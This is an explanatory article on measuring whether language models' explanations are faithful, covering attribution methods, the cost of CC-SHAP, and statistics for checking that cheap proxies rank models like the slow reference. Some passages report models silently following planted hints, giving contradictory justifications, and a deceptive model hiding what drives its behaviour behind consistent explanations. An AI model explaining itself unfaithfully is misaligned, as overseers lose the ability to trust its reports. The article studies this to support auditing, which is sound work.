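# Cheap Proxies for Expensive Interpretability Metrics, and Whether They Rank Models the Same Way

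## What attribution-based faithfulness scores measure and why they are slow

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When asked why it gave an answer, it usually supplies a fluent reason, but that reason is also generated text and is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the model's answer, and researchers have proposed many tests of it.

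Some faithfulness tests use attributions, which are lists of numbers measuring how much each part of the input contributed to an output. The evaluator computes one list for the answer and another for the explanation, then checks whether the same parts of the question contributed most to both. A careful comparison takes hundreds of model runs per question, which is manageable for a small model and a hundred questions but very slow for a large model and many thousands. Evaluators therefore substitute faster measurements, or proxies, and anyone who audits a model needs to know whether a proxy would flag the same answers, and the same models, as the slow measurement.

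*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model from Meta's Llama family that picked "windy" in a multiple-choice question. The word "sails" contributed heavily to that choice. The researchers sampled several explanations from the same model and compared each one's attribution with the answer's. The best match was an explanation that wind fills sails, and the worst was about calm seas.

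### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. An explanation can have either property without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge would be better off with no explanation than with a convincing one that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

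Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human graders cannot measure faithfulness. A person who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them, so graders score plausibility instead. Checking whether an explanation makes its readers more accurate does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights contain no information about what the model used.

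Models do give unfaithful explanations in practice. Researchers usually demonstrate this by planting a hint in the prompt. If they add "my friend thinks it was calm" to the sailing prompt, the model may switch its answer to "calm" and justify it with remarks about the sea, never mentioning the friend. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises several experiments in which models frequently followed such hints without acknowledging them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the failure as a shortcut in which information goes straight from the prompt to the answer and bypasses the stated reasoning. Models also give unfaithful explanations without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which frontier models, the most capable of their time, answered "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than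 X, so at least one of the two justifications must be wrong.

These experiments all concern the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, as when someone asks the model why it said "windy". *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the model generates post-hoc explanations by the same process as any other text, with no access to a record of how it made the prediction. A chain of thought can influence the answer, though the hint experiments show that a model can also reach its answer without relying on it.

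### Four ways to compute an attribution

Attribution methods estimate what drove an output without asking the model. In the formulas below, the input has n tokens, and F is the full set of them. For any subset S of F, f(S) is the probability that the model assigns to its original output when the evaluator masks every token outside S, for instance by replacing it with a meaningless padding token.

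Leave-one-out (LOO) is the change in the output's probability when the evaluator removes one token and keeps everything else:

LOO(i) = f(F) − f(F without i)

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players who cooperated. Here it is a token's average contribution over all subsets of the other tokens that could be present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the standard formula:

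φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ], summed over every S that leaves out i

The factorials weight the subsets so that every order of adding the tokens counts equally. Leave-one-out is the single term of this sum where S contains all the other tokens, and it has weight 1/n.

LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, mask random parts of the input many times, record the output each time, and fit a linear model to the results. The fit gives more weight to masked versions that stay close to the original. With z standing for one masked version, written as a row of ones (token kept) and zeros (token masked), LIME looks for the list of weights w that minimises

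Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − w·z ]²

where π(z) shrinks as z moves away from the full input. The method also penalises complexity, so that only a few words receive a weight. The weights are the attribution.

Gradient attribution removes nothing. It estimates a token's contribution from the slope of the output with respect to that token, which the evaluator obtains from a backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network from output to input. In a common version,

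G(i) = x(i) · ∂f/∂x(i)

where x(i) is the vector of numbers that represents token i inside the model. A more careful variant, integrated gradients, adds up slopes at several points on a path from a blank input to the real one. Admoni and colleagues use 25 such points.

The slow tests are based on Shapley values because only Shapley values meet three conditions that Lundberg and Lee set for an attribution: the scores add up to the model's output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's regression recovers Shapley values if π takes one particular form, which LIME's usual choice of π does not have.

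The theorem covers only how scores are calculated from f(S), and f(S) depends on what the evaluator uses in place of the missing words. A language model has no input that means "word absent", so inserting a padding token, deleting the word and substituting a typical word can each give a different f(S). Any list with one number per token also loses detail about how tokens interact. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption behind such lists, that the parts of an input contribute independently, but do not endorse it.

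### From two attributions to one score

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, use Shapley values to compute a score for explanations called CC-SHAP. It measures self-consistency, the degree to which the same input parts drive the answer and the explanation. They consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a model could draw on the same words for both outputs and still process them quite differently. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for agreement between a model's behaviour and the reasoning in its explanations. It also distinguishes self-consistency from faithfulness, because a self-consistent model may have reached its answer by a different internal process from the one its explanation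 describes. A low CC-SHAP score is at least a warning that an explanation may be unfaithful, but how much a high score proves is disputed.

The procedure starts from the question, the model's answer and its explanation. The evaluator masks subsets of the question's tokens and records, for each subset, the probability that the model gives to the answer. The evaluator uses these probabilities to estimate a Shapley value for each input token, then does the same for every token of the explanation.

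Raw Shapley values for different outputs are not comparable, because their size depends on how probable the output was to begin with and on the extra prompt text that elicits the explanation. CC-SHAP therefore divides each value by the sum of the absolute values over all input tokens:

r(i) = φ(i) / Σ |φ(j)|

This contribution ratio lies between −1 and 1, and is negative for a token that made the output less likely. (The Shapley formula in Parcalabescu and Frank's paper gives values n times the standard ones, but this division cancels the factor.) When an answer or explanation has several tokens, each of them yields a list of ratios, and the evaluator averages these lists into one. Finally, the evaluator compares the answer's list with the explanation's list by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

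The sailing prompt is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the evaluator masks only "sails", "full" and "today" and leaves "Weather?" in place. These three tokens have eight subsets. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Visible tokens | Probability of "windy" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| sails | 0.52 |
| full | 0.34 |
| today | 0.16 |
| sails, full | 0.64 |
| sails, today | 0.58 |
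| full, today | 0.40 |
| sails, full, today | 0.70 |

With three tokens, the formula gives a weight of 1/3 to the empty subset, 1/6 to each subset of one token and 1/3 to the subset of two. For "sails", the four differences are 0.42 (added to nothing), 0.30 (added to "full"), 0.42 (added to "today") and 0.30 (added to both). Their weighted sum is 0.14 + 0.05 + 0.07 + 0.10 = 0.36. The same calculation gives 0.18 for "full" and 0.06 for "today". The three values add up to 0.60, the difference between 0.70 with everything visible and 0.10 with nothing visible. Dividing each by 0.60 gives ratios of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

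Leave-one-out needs only the bottom four rows of the table and gives 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06. The order of the tokens is the same, but the values add up to 0.48, not 0.60, because "sails" and "full" partly overlap, and removing either one leaves their shared contribution in place.

Now suppose the model's explanation is two tokens, "Wind pushes", and the Shapley values of the three input tokens are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04 for "Wind" and 0.08, 0.10 and 0.02 for "pushes". The ratios are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 for "Wind" and 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 for "pushes", which average to 0.5, 0.4, 0.1. An alternative explanation begins "Calm seas", with values of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.14 for "Calm" and 0.02, −0.03 and 0.05 for "seas".

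| Input token | Ratio for the answer "windy" | Average ratio for "Wind pushes" | Average ratio for "Calm seas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| sails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| full | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| today | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cosine with the answer (CC-SHAP) | | 0.98 | 0.35 |

The first explanation relies on the words that produced the answer. The second relies on "today", which hardly affected the answer, so its score is much lower. One advantage of this method is that no one has to judge whether the explanation makes sense, whereas tests that plant a hint need a person or program to decide whether the explanation mentions it.

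Normalising gives "wind" and "pushes" equal weight in the average, even though "wind" depended on the input twice as strongly (the absolute values sum to 0.40 and 0.20). In a long explanation, many tokens follow almost automatically from the words just before them and depend very little on the question. Normalising scales up their tiny Shapley values until the absolute values have the same sum as any other token's. Parcalabescu and Frank's code includes a check for tokens with almost no input contribution, which they describe as very rare.

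Other studies have also used this approach. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) includes CC-SHAP among its measures in a study of quantized models, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applies Shapley values more directly, comparing the features a model names as important in financial prediction tasks, such as forecasting bankruptcy, with those features' Shapley values. Admoni and colleagues found CC-SHAP too slow to use at scale, so they kept its comparison of answer with explanation but replaced the Shapley step with LIME and integrated gradients.

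### Where the time goes

The number of subsets doubles with every token. Three tokens have 8 subsets, twenty have about a million, and a hundred have roughly 10³⁰, so nobody computes exact Shapley values for a real prompt. Parcalabescu and Frank instead draw a random sample of 2p + 1 masked versions of an input with p tokens. A 100-token question therefore requires 201 masked inputs for the answer and another 201 for the separate calculation on the explanation. By comparison, a test that plants a hint can require only two runs of the model.

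Parcalabescu and Frank report a running time of about four minutes per example, which they give as the reason for using only 100 examples per task. At that rate, testing one model on one task takes nearly seven hours, and testing all 11 models on all five tasks takes about fifteen days of computing for each kind of explanation. They also used only models whose weights anyone can download. Running the method repeatedly through a company's paid API becomes expensive, and these APIs often don't provide the output probabilities that the method needs.

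A hundred examples may be enough to describe a model's average behaviour roughly, but some other purposes need far more. Admoni and colleagues, for example, built a collection of more than 85,000 answers with 428,000 explanations to train models to give more self-consistent explanations. At four minutes per answer, not counting the extra explanations, CC-SHAP would have taken 236 days.

However, minutes are a poor unit for comparing methods. Admoni and colleagues ran LIME with 500 masked inputs, which is more than 2p + 1 for any question shorter than 250 tokens. If LIME was still much faster, the difference must come from hardware, software or how many inputs the machine processed at once, so it is weak evidence about the methods themselves. Running time also depends on the model being explained. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction took under three seconds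 for one kind of model and around ten minutes for an image-recognition network. The forward pass, one run of the model over a text, is a more reliable unit.

The cost of a forward pass follows a simple rule. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that its training has set, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token that the model reads. So

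operations per forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derives the rule, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses the same accounting. The rule leaves out attention, the step that compares tokens with one another, which takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. This omission is harmless for most questions and explanations. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, attention comes to dominate in a large model only beyond about 64,000 tokens. A more important correction for current systems is to count only the parameters each token uses, because many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many components.

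For a model with 8 billion parameters, a 100-token question and a 100-token explanation, one pass over the whole text takes 2 × 8 billion × 200, or 3.2 trillion, operations. Scoring 201 masked versions of the question with the answer, and 201 with the explanation, takes about 960 trillion operations, roughly 300 times as many as the single pass. This ratio is the same for a model of any size, so scoring an example with a model that has 100 times as many active parameters takes 100 times as many operations.

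The same rule can be used to estimate the compute for the gradient method. A backward pass in training takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, because it computes gradients for both the parameters and the activations. Attribution to input tokens needs only the activation gradients, so a single gradient attribution should take about as much compute as two forward passes, compared with 201 for the sampled Shapley values of the same output. Leave-one-out falls in between, with one forward pass per token and one for the complete input.

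A speedup of this size is useful only if the faster scores lead to the same decisions. CC-SHAP defines no score below which an explanation counts as unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, to be assessed for particular models and tasks or for particular inputs. An auditor with limited time wants to know which outputs look least faithful, so that someone can examine them, and which of several models looks least faithful, so that someone can decide whether to deploy it. Answering these questions only requires a proxy to rank outputs and models in the same order as the slow measurement, even if it doesn't reproduce the scores or the Shapley values. For example, a proxy that scored the two sailing explanations 0.60 and 0.20, where CC-SHAP gives 0.98 and 0.35, would get both scores wrong but still correctly show the auditor which explanation scored lower.

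## How to test whether a proxy keeps the ranking of models

An evaluator can test whether a proxy ranks models the same way as the slow measurement by running both on the same examples from several models and comparing the results. The slow measurement, called the reference measure, would usually be CC-SHAP for attribution-based tests. Researchers in machine translation and text summarisation have long run such comparisons because they replace expensive human ratings with automatic scores. More recently, evaluators who use one language model to judge the answers of others have had to test those judges against people. The same statistics apply to attributions, and evaluators can make the same mistakes when using them.

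### Choosing models and examples

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, compared more than 40 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that the measured agreement between two benchmarks depended heavily on which models were tested. For one pair of chatbot benchmarks, the rank correlation ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the number of models. With only a handful of models, the correlation had a standard deviation near 0.25 across random selections. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, drawn at random from a range of sizes, architectures and training methods.

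A varied set of models also makes the test easier to pass. Almost any two measurements will rank a very strong model above a very weak one, but Perlitz and colleagues found lower agreement among models that were close together in the ranking. The top three were almost never in the same order on different benchmarks. A high correlation over models of every size therefore tells an auditor little about how to choose between two similar frontier models, and the auditor should also check agreement within groups of five or ten neighbours in the ranking. Ten versions of one model provide less evidence than ten separate models, because a quirk of the proxy would probably affect all the versions in the same way.

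The proxy and the reference must score the same questions, answers and explanations. If they scored different sampled explanations, the evaluator would count the difference between the explanations as proxy error.

### Three levels of agreement

With both sets of scores in hand, the evaluator can compare them at three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator ranks | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
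| Token | The input tokens of one example, by contribution | Which words drove this answer |
| Output | The outputs of one model, by faithfulness score | Which explanations someone should examine |
| Model | The models, by average score | Which model looks least faithful |

A proxy can agree with the original metric at one level and disagree at the next. CC-SHAP compares two lists of contributions, so a proxy can rank the tokens correctly in every list and still rank the outputs incorrectly. Suppose the contribution ratios for an answer are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. One explanation has ratios of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, and another has 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30. Their cosine similarities with the answer are 0.93 and 0.90, so the first explanation scores higher. A proxy that squares every ratio keeps the token order in all three lists, but the similarities become 0.80 and 0.84, so the second explanation scores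 higher.

An output-level correlation can hold either the model or the input fixed. An auditor looking for the worst explanations of one model should correlate the proxy and expensive scores across that model's examples, and then average the correlations over models. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, instead hold the input fixed and correlate across systems, which shows whether a metric can be used to pick out the best summary of a given document. Their system-level correlation, which corresponds to the model level here, is computed by averaging each system's scores over all inputs and then correlating the averages.

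Some proxies give only a verdict, faithful or unfaithful. The share of matching verdicts is then a poor statistic, because much of the matching happens by chance. If proxy and reference each flag 10% of outputs independently of one another, they agree on 82% of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this case, 90% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges and found that kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement on one benchmark.

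### Bias and noise

The output and model levels come apart because averaging removes some errors and keeps others. A model's average proxy score can be written as

P(m) = a + b × T(m) + d(m) + e(m)

where T(m) is the model's true score, meaning the average that the reference would give without measurement noise. The constants a and b are the same for every model, and b is positive. The term d(m) is model-specific bias, the proxy's systematic error for that model. The last term, e(m), is noise, and its typical size is σ/√n for n examples, where σ is the noise on a single output.

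Subtracting one model's proxy score from another's cancels the constant a, so a proxy that scores every model 0.2 too high still ranks them the same way. The multiplier b changes the size of the gaps between models but not their order. The noise shrinks as n grows, but the difference between the two models' biases remains no matter how many examples the evaluator runs. If that difference is larger than b times the true gap and has the opposite sign, the proxy reverses the ranking of the two models.

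Take three models with true scores of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18, and let a be 0 and b be 1.

| Model | True score | Bias | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | +0.06 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The proxy reverses the order of the three models. Yet within each model it shifts every output's score by the same amount, so it ranks that model's outputs perfectly, and an auditor could safely use it to choose which of that model's explanations to examine. Pooling all three models' outputs into one correlation would not reveal the reversal, since the correlation is 0.97 if the true scores of each model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025), in *JuStRank*, criticise the usual validation of language-model judges for this reason. It does not account for which system wrote each response, so it misses a judge's bias towards particular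 systems.

Suppose instead that the proxy is unbiased but very noisy, with a σ of 0.3 on each output. If the true scores within a model have a standard deviation of 0.1, the correlation between proxy and true score across its outputs is only about 0.32, too weak for picking out individual explanations. The proxy would still rank two neighbouring models in the wrong order about one time in six with 100 outputs per model, but only about one time in 700 with 1,000. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tables, derives the general result that the expected agreement between two independent noisy benchmarks approaches 1 as they grow, at a rate that depends on the two models hardest to tell apart.

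Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found both patterns in one dataset. They had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted, and compared the resulting rankings of nine chatbots. Two cheap judges, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed only weakly with individual votes (kappas of 0.27 and 0.30), but each ordered 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots as people did. Some of the disagreement on single answers must come from noise in the votes, since each was cast by one user. People had a clear preference in 23 of the chatbot pairs, and 25 verdicts from either cheap judge were enough to recover it reliably for 22 of them. Even with 100 verdicts, GPT-6 Luna failed for 16 of the 23, and the two larger Anthropic judges failed for 6 and 8. Han and Kim attribute such failures to bias, although some of these pairs may have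 been too close for 100 verdicts to separate.

A correlation between rankings can miss systematic errors in a proxy. In the same study, Han and Kim simulated judges whose disagreements with people fell at random, and the range of simulated correlations included the observed one for every judge. Nine systems were too few for the ranking to show whether the errors were systematic. A more direct check is to calculate the average difference between proxy and reference scores for each model, with its standard error, after converting the proxy to the reference's scale if necessary. Average differences that vary between models by much more than their standard errors are evidence of bias.

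This can be done with published counts for two tests of explanation faithfulness. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied both tests to four models' explanations on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and the tests disagreed on 48% of outputs on average. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 131 explanations passed only the first test and 37 passed only the second. For OpenAI's 4o-mini, the counts were 95 and 63. With about 310 explanations per model, the first test's pass rate was therefore 30 percentage points higher than the second's for Llama and 10 points higher for 4o-mini. A 10-point gap shared by both models would not affect their ranking, but Llama's gap is 20 points larger, which is more than chance would plausibly produce in a sample of this size. If the second test put Llama 15 points behind 4o-mini, the first would put it 5 points ahead.

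von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, study this problem in machine translation. They examined XCOMET, the best automatic metric in a 2023 competition, whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with expert ratings of individual Chinese-to-English segments. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average expert rating of −5.2 for the system that experts placed first, and −10.2 for the one they placed last. XCOMET moved the last of the 15 systems up to twelfth, and moved the twelfth down to last. To measure the bias, von Däniken and colleagues fit one curve that converts XCOMET scores to expert ratings for all systems together, and one curve for each system. The gap between a system's average under the common curve and its actual average rating is its expected deviation. These ran from −0.82 to +2.00, a spread of 2.8 points, while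 the experts' averages spanned 4.5.

Some of that spread would appear even without bias. Fitting a common curve to noisy scores pulls every system's estimate towards the overall average, which overrates bad systems and underrates good ones without changing their order. The expected deviations broadly follow this pattern, so they probably overstate the bias. The changes in rank are better evidence of bias, although several of the systems that changed places had nearly equal ratings.

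A biased metric can exaggerate a system's lead without changing the ranking. *Favi-Score* (2024) points out that this can happen when the metric favours a system that people also rank highly. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports a complete reversal in a test of search systems. Human assessors ranked certain reference systems above every system based on a language model, while language-model judges ranked them below.

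Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use a similar decomposition to work out how much more testing would help. They study leaderboards for AI agents, where each model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. A scaffold that helps every model equally leaves the ranking alone, but one that suits some models better than others can change it. A proxy has the same role as a scaffold here. With a single proxy on the reference's scale, and bias unrelated to the true scores, their formula becomes

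squared correlation with the true scores = V(true) / [ V(true) + V(bias) + V(noise)/n ]

where V is variance, taken across models for the true scores and the biases and across single outputs for the noise. More examples shrink only the last term. If the biases vary as much as the true scores do, the squared correlation can never exceed 0.5, and the correlation can never exceed 0.71. In the leaderboards that Hardy and colleagues analysed, even infinitely many extra tasks would have raised the squared correlation for model rankings by at most 0.097 when the shortage was of scaffolds.

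### Rank statistics and what chance produces

Several statistics describe how well two rankings of k models agree. Spearman's correlation uses the difference between each model's two ranks, written D:

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / [ k(k² − 1) ]

Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, which is easier to interpret than either correlation coefficient. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses both coefficients to check shortened benchmarks against full ones.

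Suppose the reference ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and the proxy ranks them B, A, C, E, D.

| Statistic | In this example | Perfect agreement | Expected by chance, k models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of reversed pairs | 2 of 10 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Same top choice | no | yes | 1/k |
| Overlap of the top three | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3/k |

The proxy picks the wrong model as the best and the wrong one as the worst, despite a correlation of 0.8. The perfect overlap of the top three is limited evidence of agreement, because with five models the average overlap by chance is 60%. This falls to 25% with 12 models and 4% with 75.

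Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is not interchangeable with Kendall's tau. Perlitz and colleagues found that Pearson's was about 0.2 higher on the same data, yet some studies apply one threshold to both. Converting tau into a count of reversed pairs avoids the confusion. Of Han and Kim's five judges, two had a tau of 0.89 (2 of 36 pairs reversed), two had 0.67 (6 reversed) and one had 0.17 (15 reversed). Han and Kim had preregistered a prediction that the median tau would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

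### How many models are enough

A correlation over a few models is a rough estimate. The usual approximate interval comes from Fisher's transformation, which Deutsch and colleagues give with the correction for Spearman's coefficient:

tanh[ arctanh(ρ) ± 1.96 × √(1 + ρ²/2) / √(k − 3) ]

| Models | 95% interval if ρ = 0.5 | 95% interval if ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.73 to 0.97 | −0.46 to 0.99 |
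| 12 | −0.14 to 0.85 | 0.33 to 0.95 |
| 75 | 0.30 to 0.66 | 0.68 to 0.88 |

A correlation of 0.8 over five models is compatible with no relation between the proxy and the expensive metric. Five models have 120 possible orders, and 8 of them have a correlation of 0.8 or more with any given ranking, so a proxy that ordered the models at random would do this well one time in fifteen.

Fisher's formula assumes that scores are normally distributed, but the scores from evaluation metrics often aren't. The alternative is the bootstrap, in which the evaluator draws many new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the correlation for each, and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. The evaluator can redraw the documents, the systems, or both. Deutsch and colleagues compared these options by splitting summarisation data in half, calculating intervals on one half, and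 checking whether they contained the correlation in the other. On one dataset, nominal 95% intervals contained it 68% of the time when they redrew only the documents, 80% when they redrew only the systems, and 94% when they redrew both. Fisher's intervals contained it 85% of the time. The bootstrap doesn't make a test with five models reliable, because a typical redraw contains only three or four different ones.

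Properly calculated intervals of this kind are often wide. For ROUGE-2, a summarisation metric that counts shared word pairs, Deutsch and colleagues obtained an interval for tau of −0.09 to 0.84 over 16 systems. The metric might therefore reverse anywhere from about a tenth to just over half of the pairs of systems. Scoring more examples would not narrow the interval much. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calculated the metrics' scores over entire test sets instead of only the documents that people had rated, and the intervals from redrawing the systems narrowed by just 1% on one dataset and 6% on another.

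A published interval may also cover only one source of uncertainty. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes in companies, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. The correlation was 0.92, with a bootstrap interval of 0.50 to 0.92. The bootstrap resampled the real changes but kept the models and the benchmark's own scores fixed, so the interval does not measure how much the correlation would vary with 12 different models. Leaving out two changes at US banks lowered the correlation to 0.73.

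### The ceiling on correlation

A low correlation can come from noise in the reference metric as well as from a poor proxy. For example, CC-SHAP scores vary somewhat with the random choice of masks. A measure's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that is not noise, and it equals the squared correlation between the measured scores and their noise-free values.

Reliability limits how well two measures can correlate. Write the proxy score as X = T + noise and the reference score as Y = U + noise, where T and U are the noise-free values. If the two noises are unrelated to each other and to T and U, they add nothing to the covariance, so X and Y have the same covariance as T and U. They do add to the spread. The standard deviation of T is √R(X) times that of X, where R(X) is the reliability of X, and the same holds for U and Y. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations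 gives

Corr(X, Y) = Corr(T, U) × √( R(X) × R(Y) )

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, even a proxy whose noise-free values match the reference perfectly can reach a correlation of only √0.48, or about 0.69. An observed correlation of 0.60 would then imply an underlying correlation of 0.60/0.69, or about 0.87. The formula is exact for Pearson's correlation and a reasonable approximation for Spearman's.

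The ceiling matters most for single outputs, because their noise isn't averaged out. For the three unbiased models above, with a σ of 0.3, the reliability of the model averages rises from 0.54 with 100 outputs per model to 0.92 with 1,000. Reliability is lower when models are closely matched, because their true scores vary less while the noise stays the same.

To estimate reliability, an evaluator can run each measure twice on the same outputs, with new random masks each time, and correlate the two runs. Splitting the examples into halves and correlating the halves is less suitable because it counts variation from the choice of questions as noise. The proxy and reference share that variation when they score the same questions, so the estimated ceiling on their correlation would be too low.

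High reliability is not evidence that a measure is unbiased, because a biased measure repeats its bias in every run. Norman and colleagues found two commercially used judges that gave the same verdicts on repeated runs more than 95% of the time but were severely biased towards answers in a particular position.

### Pooling across datasets

When a proxy is tested on several datasets, pooling all the scores into one correlation can hide a ranking failure or make one appear where there is none. Suppose the reference metric gives three models 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a hard dataset and 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on an easy one, while the proxy gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the hard dataset and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on the easy one. The proxy reverses the ranking on both datasets, so the Spearman correlation is −1 on each. Pooling all six pairs of scores gives +0.54, because both metrics are higher on the easy dataset.

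Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, show how much this matters for explanation metrics. They propose a metric that rebuilds a model's predictions from an explanation and checks how closely they match the real ones. They compare it with five established metrics on 13 tabular datasets, using four kinds of model, four explanation methods (including SHAP and LIME) and 20 random splits of each dataset. They calculate the comparison in two ways, first by pooling all the results, and then by ranking the four explanation methods within each of the 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and split and averaging the resulting correlations.

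| Established metric | Pooled correlation | Average correlation within a combination |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Max-sensitivity | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Sparseness | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Complexity | −0.09 | 0.00 |

Someone choosing an explanation method for a given model and dataset needs the right-hand column. Infidelity, which tests attributions against the effects of small changes to the input, agreed moderately with the new metric on which method was better, but pooling made the two look almost unrelated. Sparseness, which measures how concentrated an attribution is, had a weak positive pooled correlation with the new metric that disappeared within combinations. The pooled correlation for sparseness had a p-value of about 10⁻³⁵, so statistical significance did not guard against this error. Such p-values are calculated as if every score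 were independent, but the splits of a dataset share most of their data. Selbæk and Hammer therefore average the scores to one value per dataset in their main tests, which leaves 13 observations. The equivalent precaution for a proxy that has to rank models is to correlate the models' scores within each dataset, average those correlations, and base the uncertainty on the number of models and datasets.

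Even a correlation calculated in this way can't show which of two disagreeing measures is wrong. To test measures individually, Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, so they knew which version was better. Faithfulness correlation, which checks attributions against the effect of replacing random groups of features, rated the intact explanation better 98% of the time. Infidelity worked well when they added heavy random noise, but when they shuffled an explanation's values, it rated the intact version better only 35% of the time. Sparseness and complexity rated the damaged explanation better in about two thirds of all comparisons. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) also judged infidelity unreliable in *DocXEval*, a study of 17 metrics on models that read documents.

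## Whether the expensive measure can serve as the reference

Testing a proxy against CC-SHAP shows how closely the proxy reproduces CC-SHAP, which is useful only if CC-SHAP can itself separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. CC-SHAP therefore needs its own test. One option is to damage explanations on purpose, as Selbæk and Hammer did with attributions, but this is harder with written explanations because usually nobody knows which of them are faithful to begin with.

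### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all existing tests of written explanations, including CC-SHAP, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Using Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, they object that the tests don't examine the process that produced the answer. Most of the tests edit the prompt or the chain of thought and check whether the model's outputs are still consistent. But unrelated processes can produce consistent outputs, since a model that has learned to imitate both answers and explanations may use different parameters for each. A deceptive model could also give consistent explanations while hiding what drives its behaviour. CC-SHAP records more than the other tests because it uses the model's probabilities, but those are still outputs.

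Parcalabescu and Frank add that there is no ground truth for checking a test's result. A model that passes may still be inconsistent, because the evaluator may not have found the edit that would expose the inconsistency. The tests also disagree. On e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, the pass rate of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. The tests therefore can't all measure the same property accurately, although one of them still could.

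How widely the argument applies depends on what an explanation claims. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, treat faithfulness as a form of accuracy, which an evaluator can assess only against a definite claim. They write about attributions and highlighted words, but the point also applies to written explanations. If "because of the sails" means that the model would have been less likely to answer "windy" without the word "sails", then masking the word tests the claim directly, whichever parameters the model used. Masking can't confirm an explanation that claims to list the steps of the computation. This seems the best reply to Parcalabescu and Frank, and it means behavioural tests still suit the many explanations that only identify which considerations mattered.

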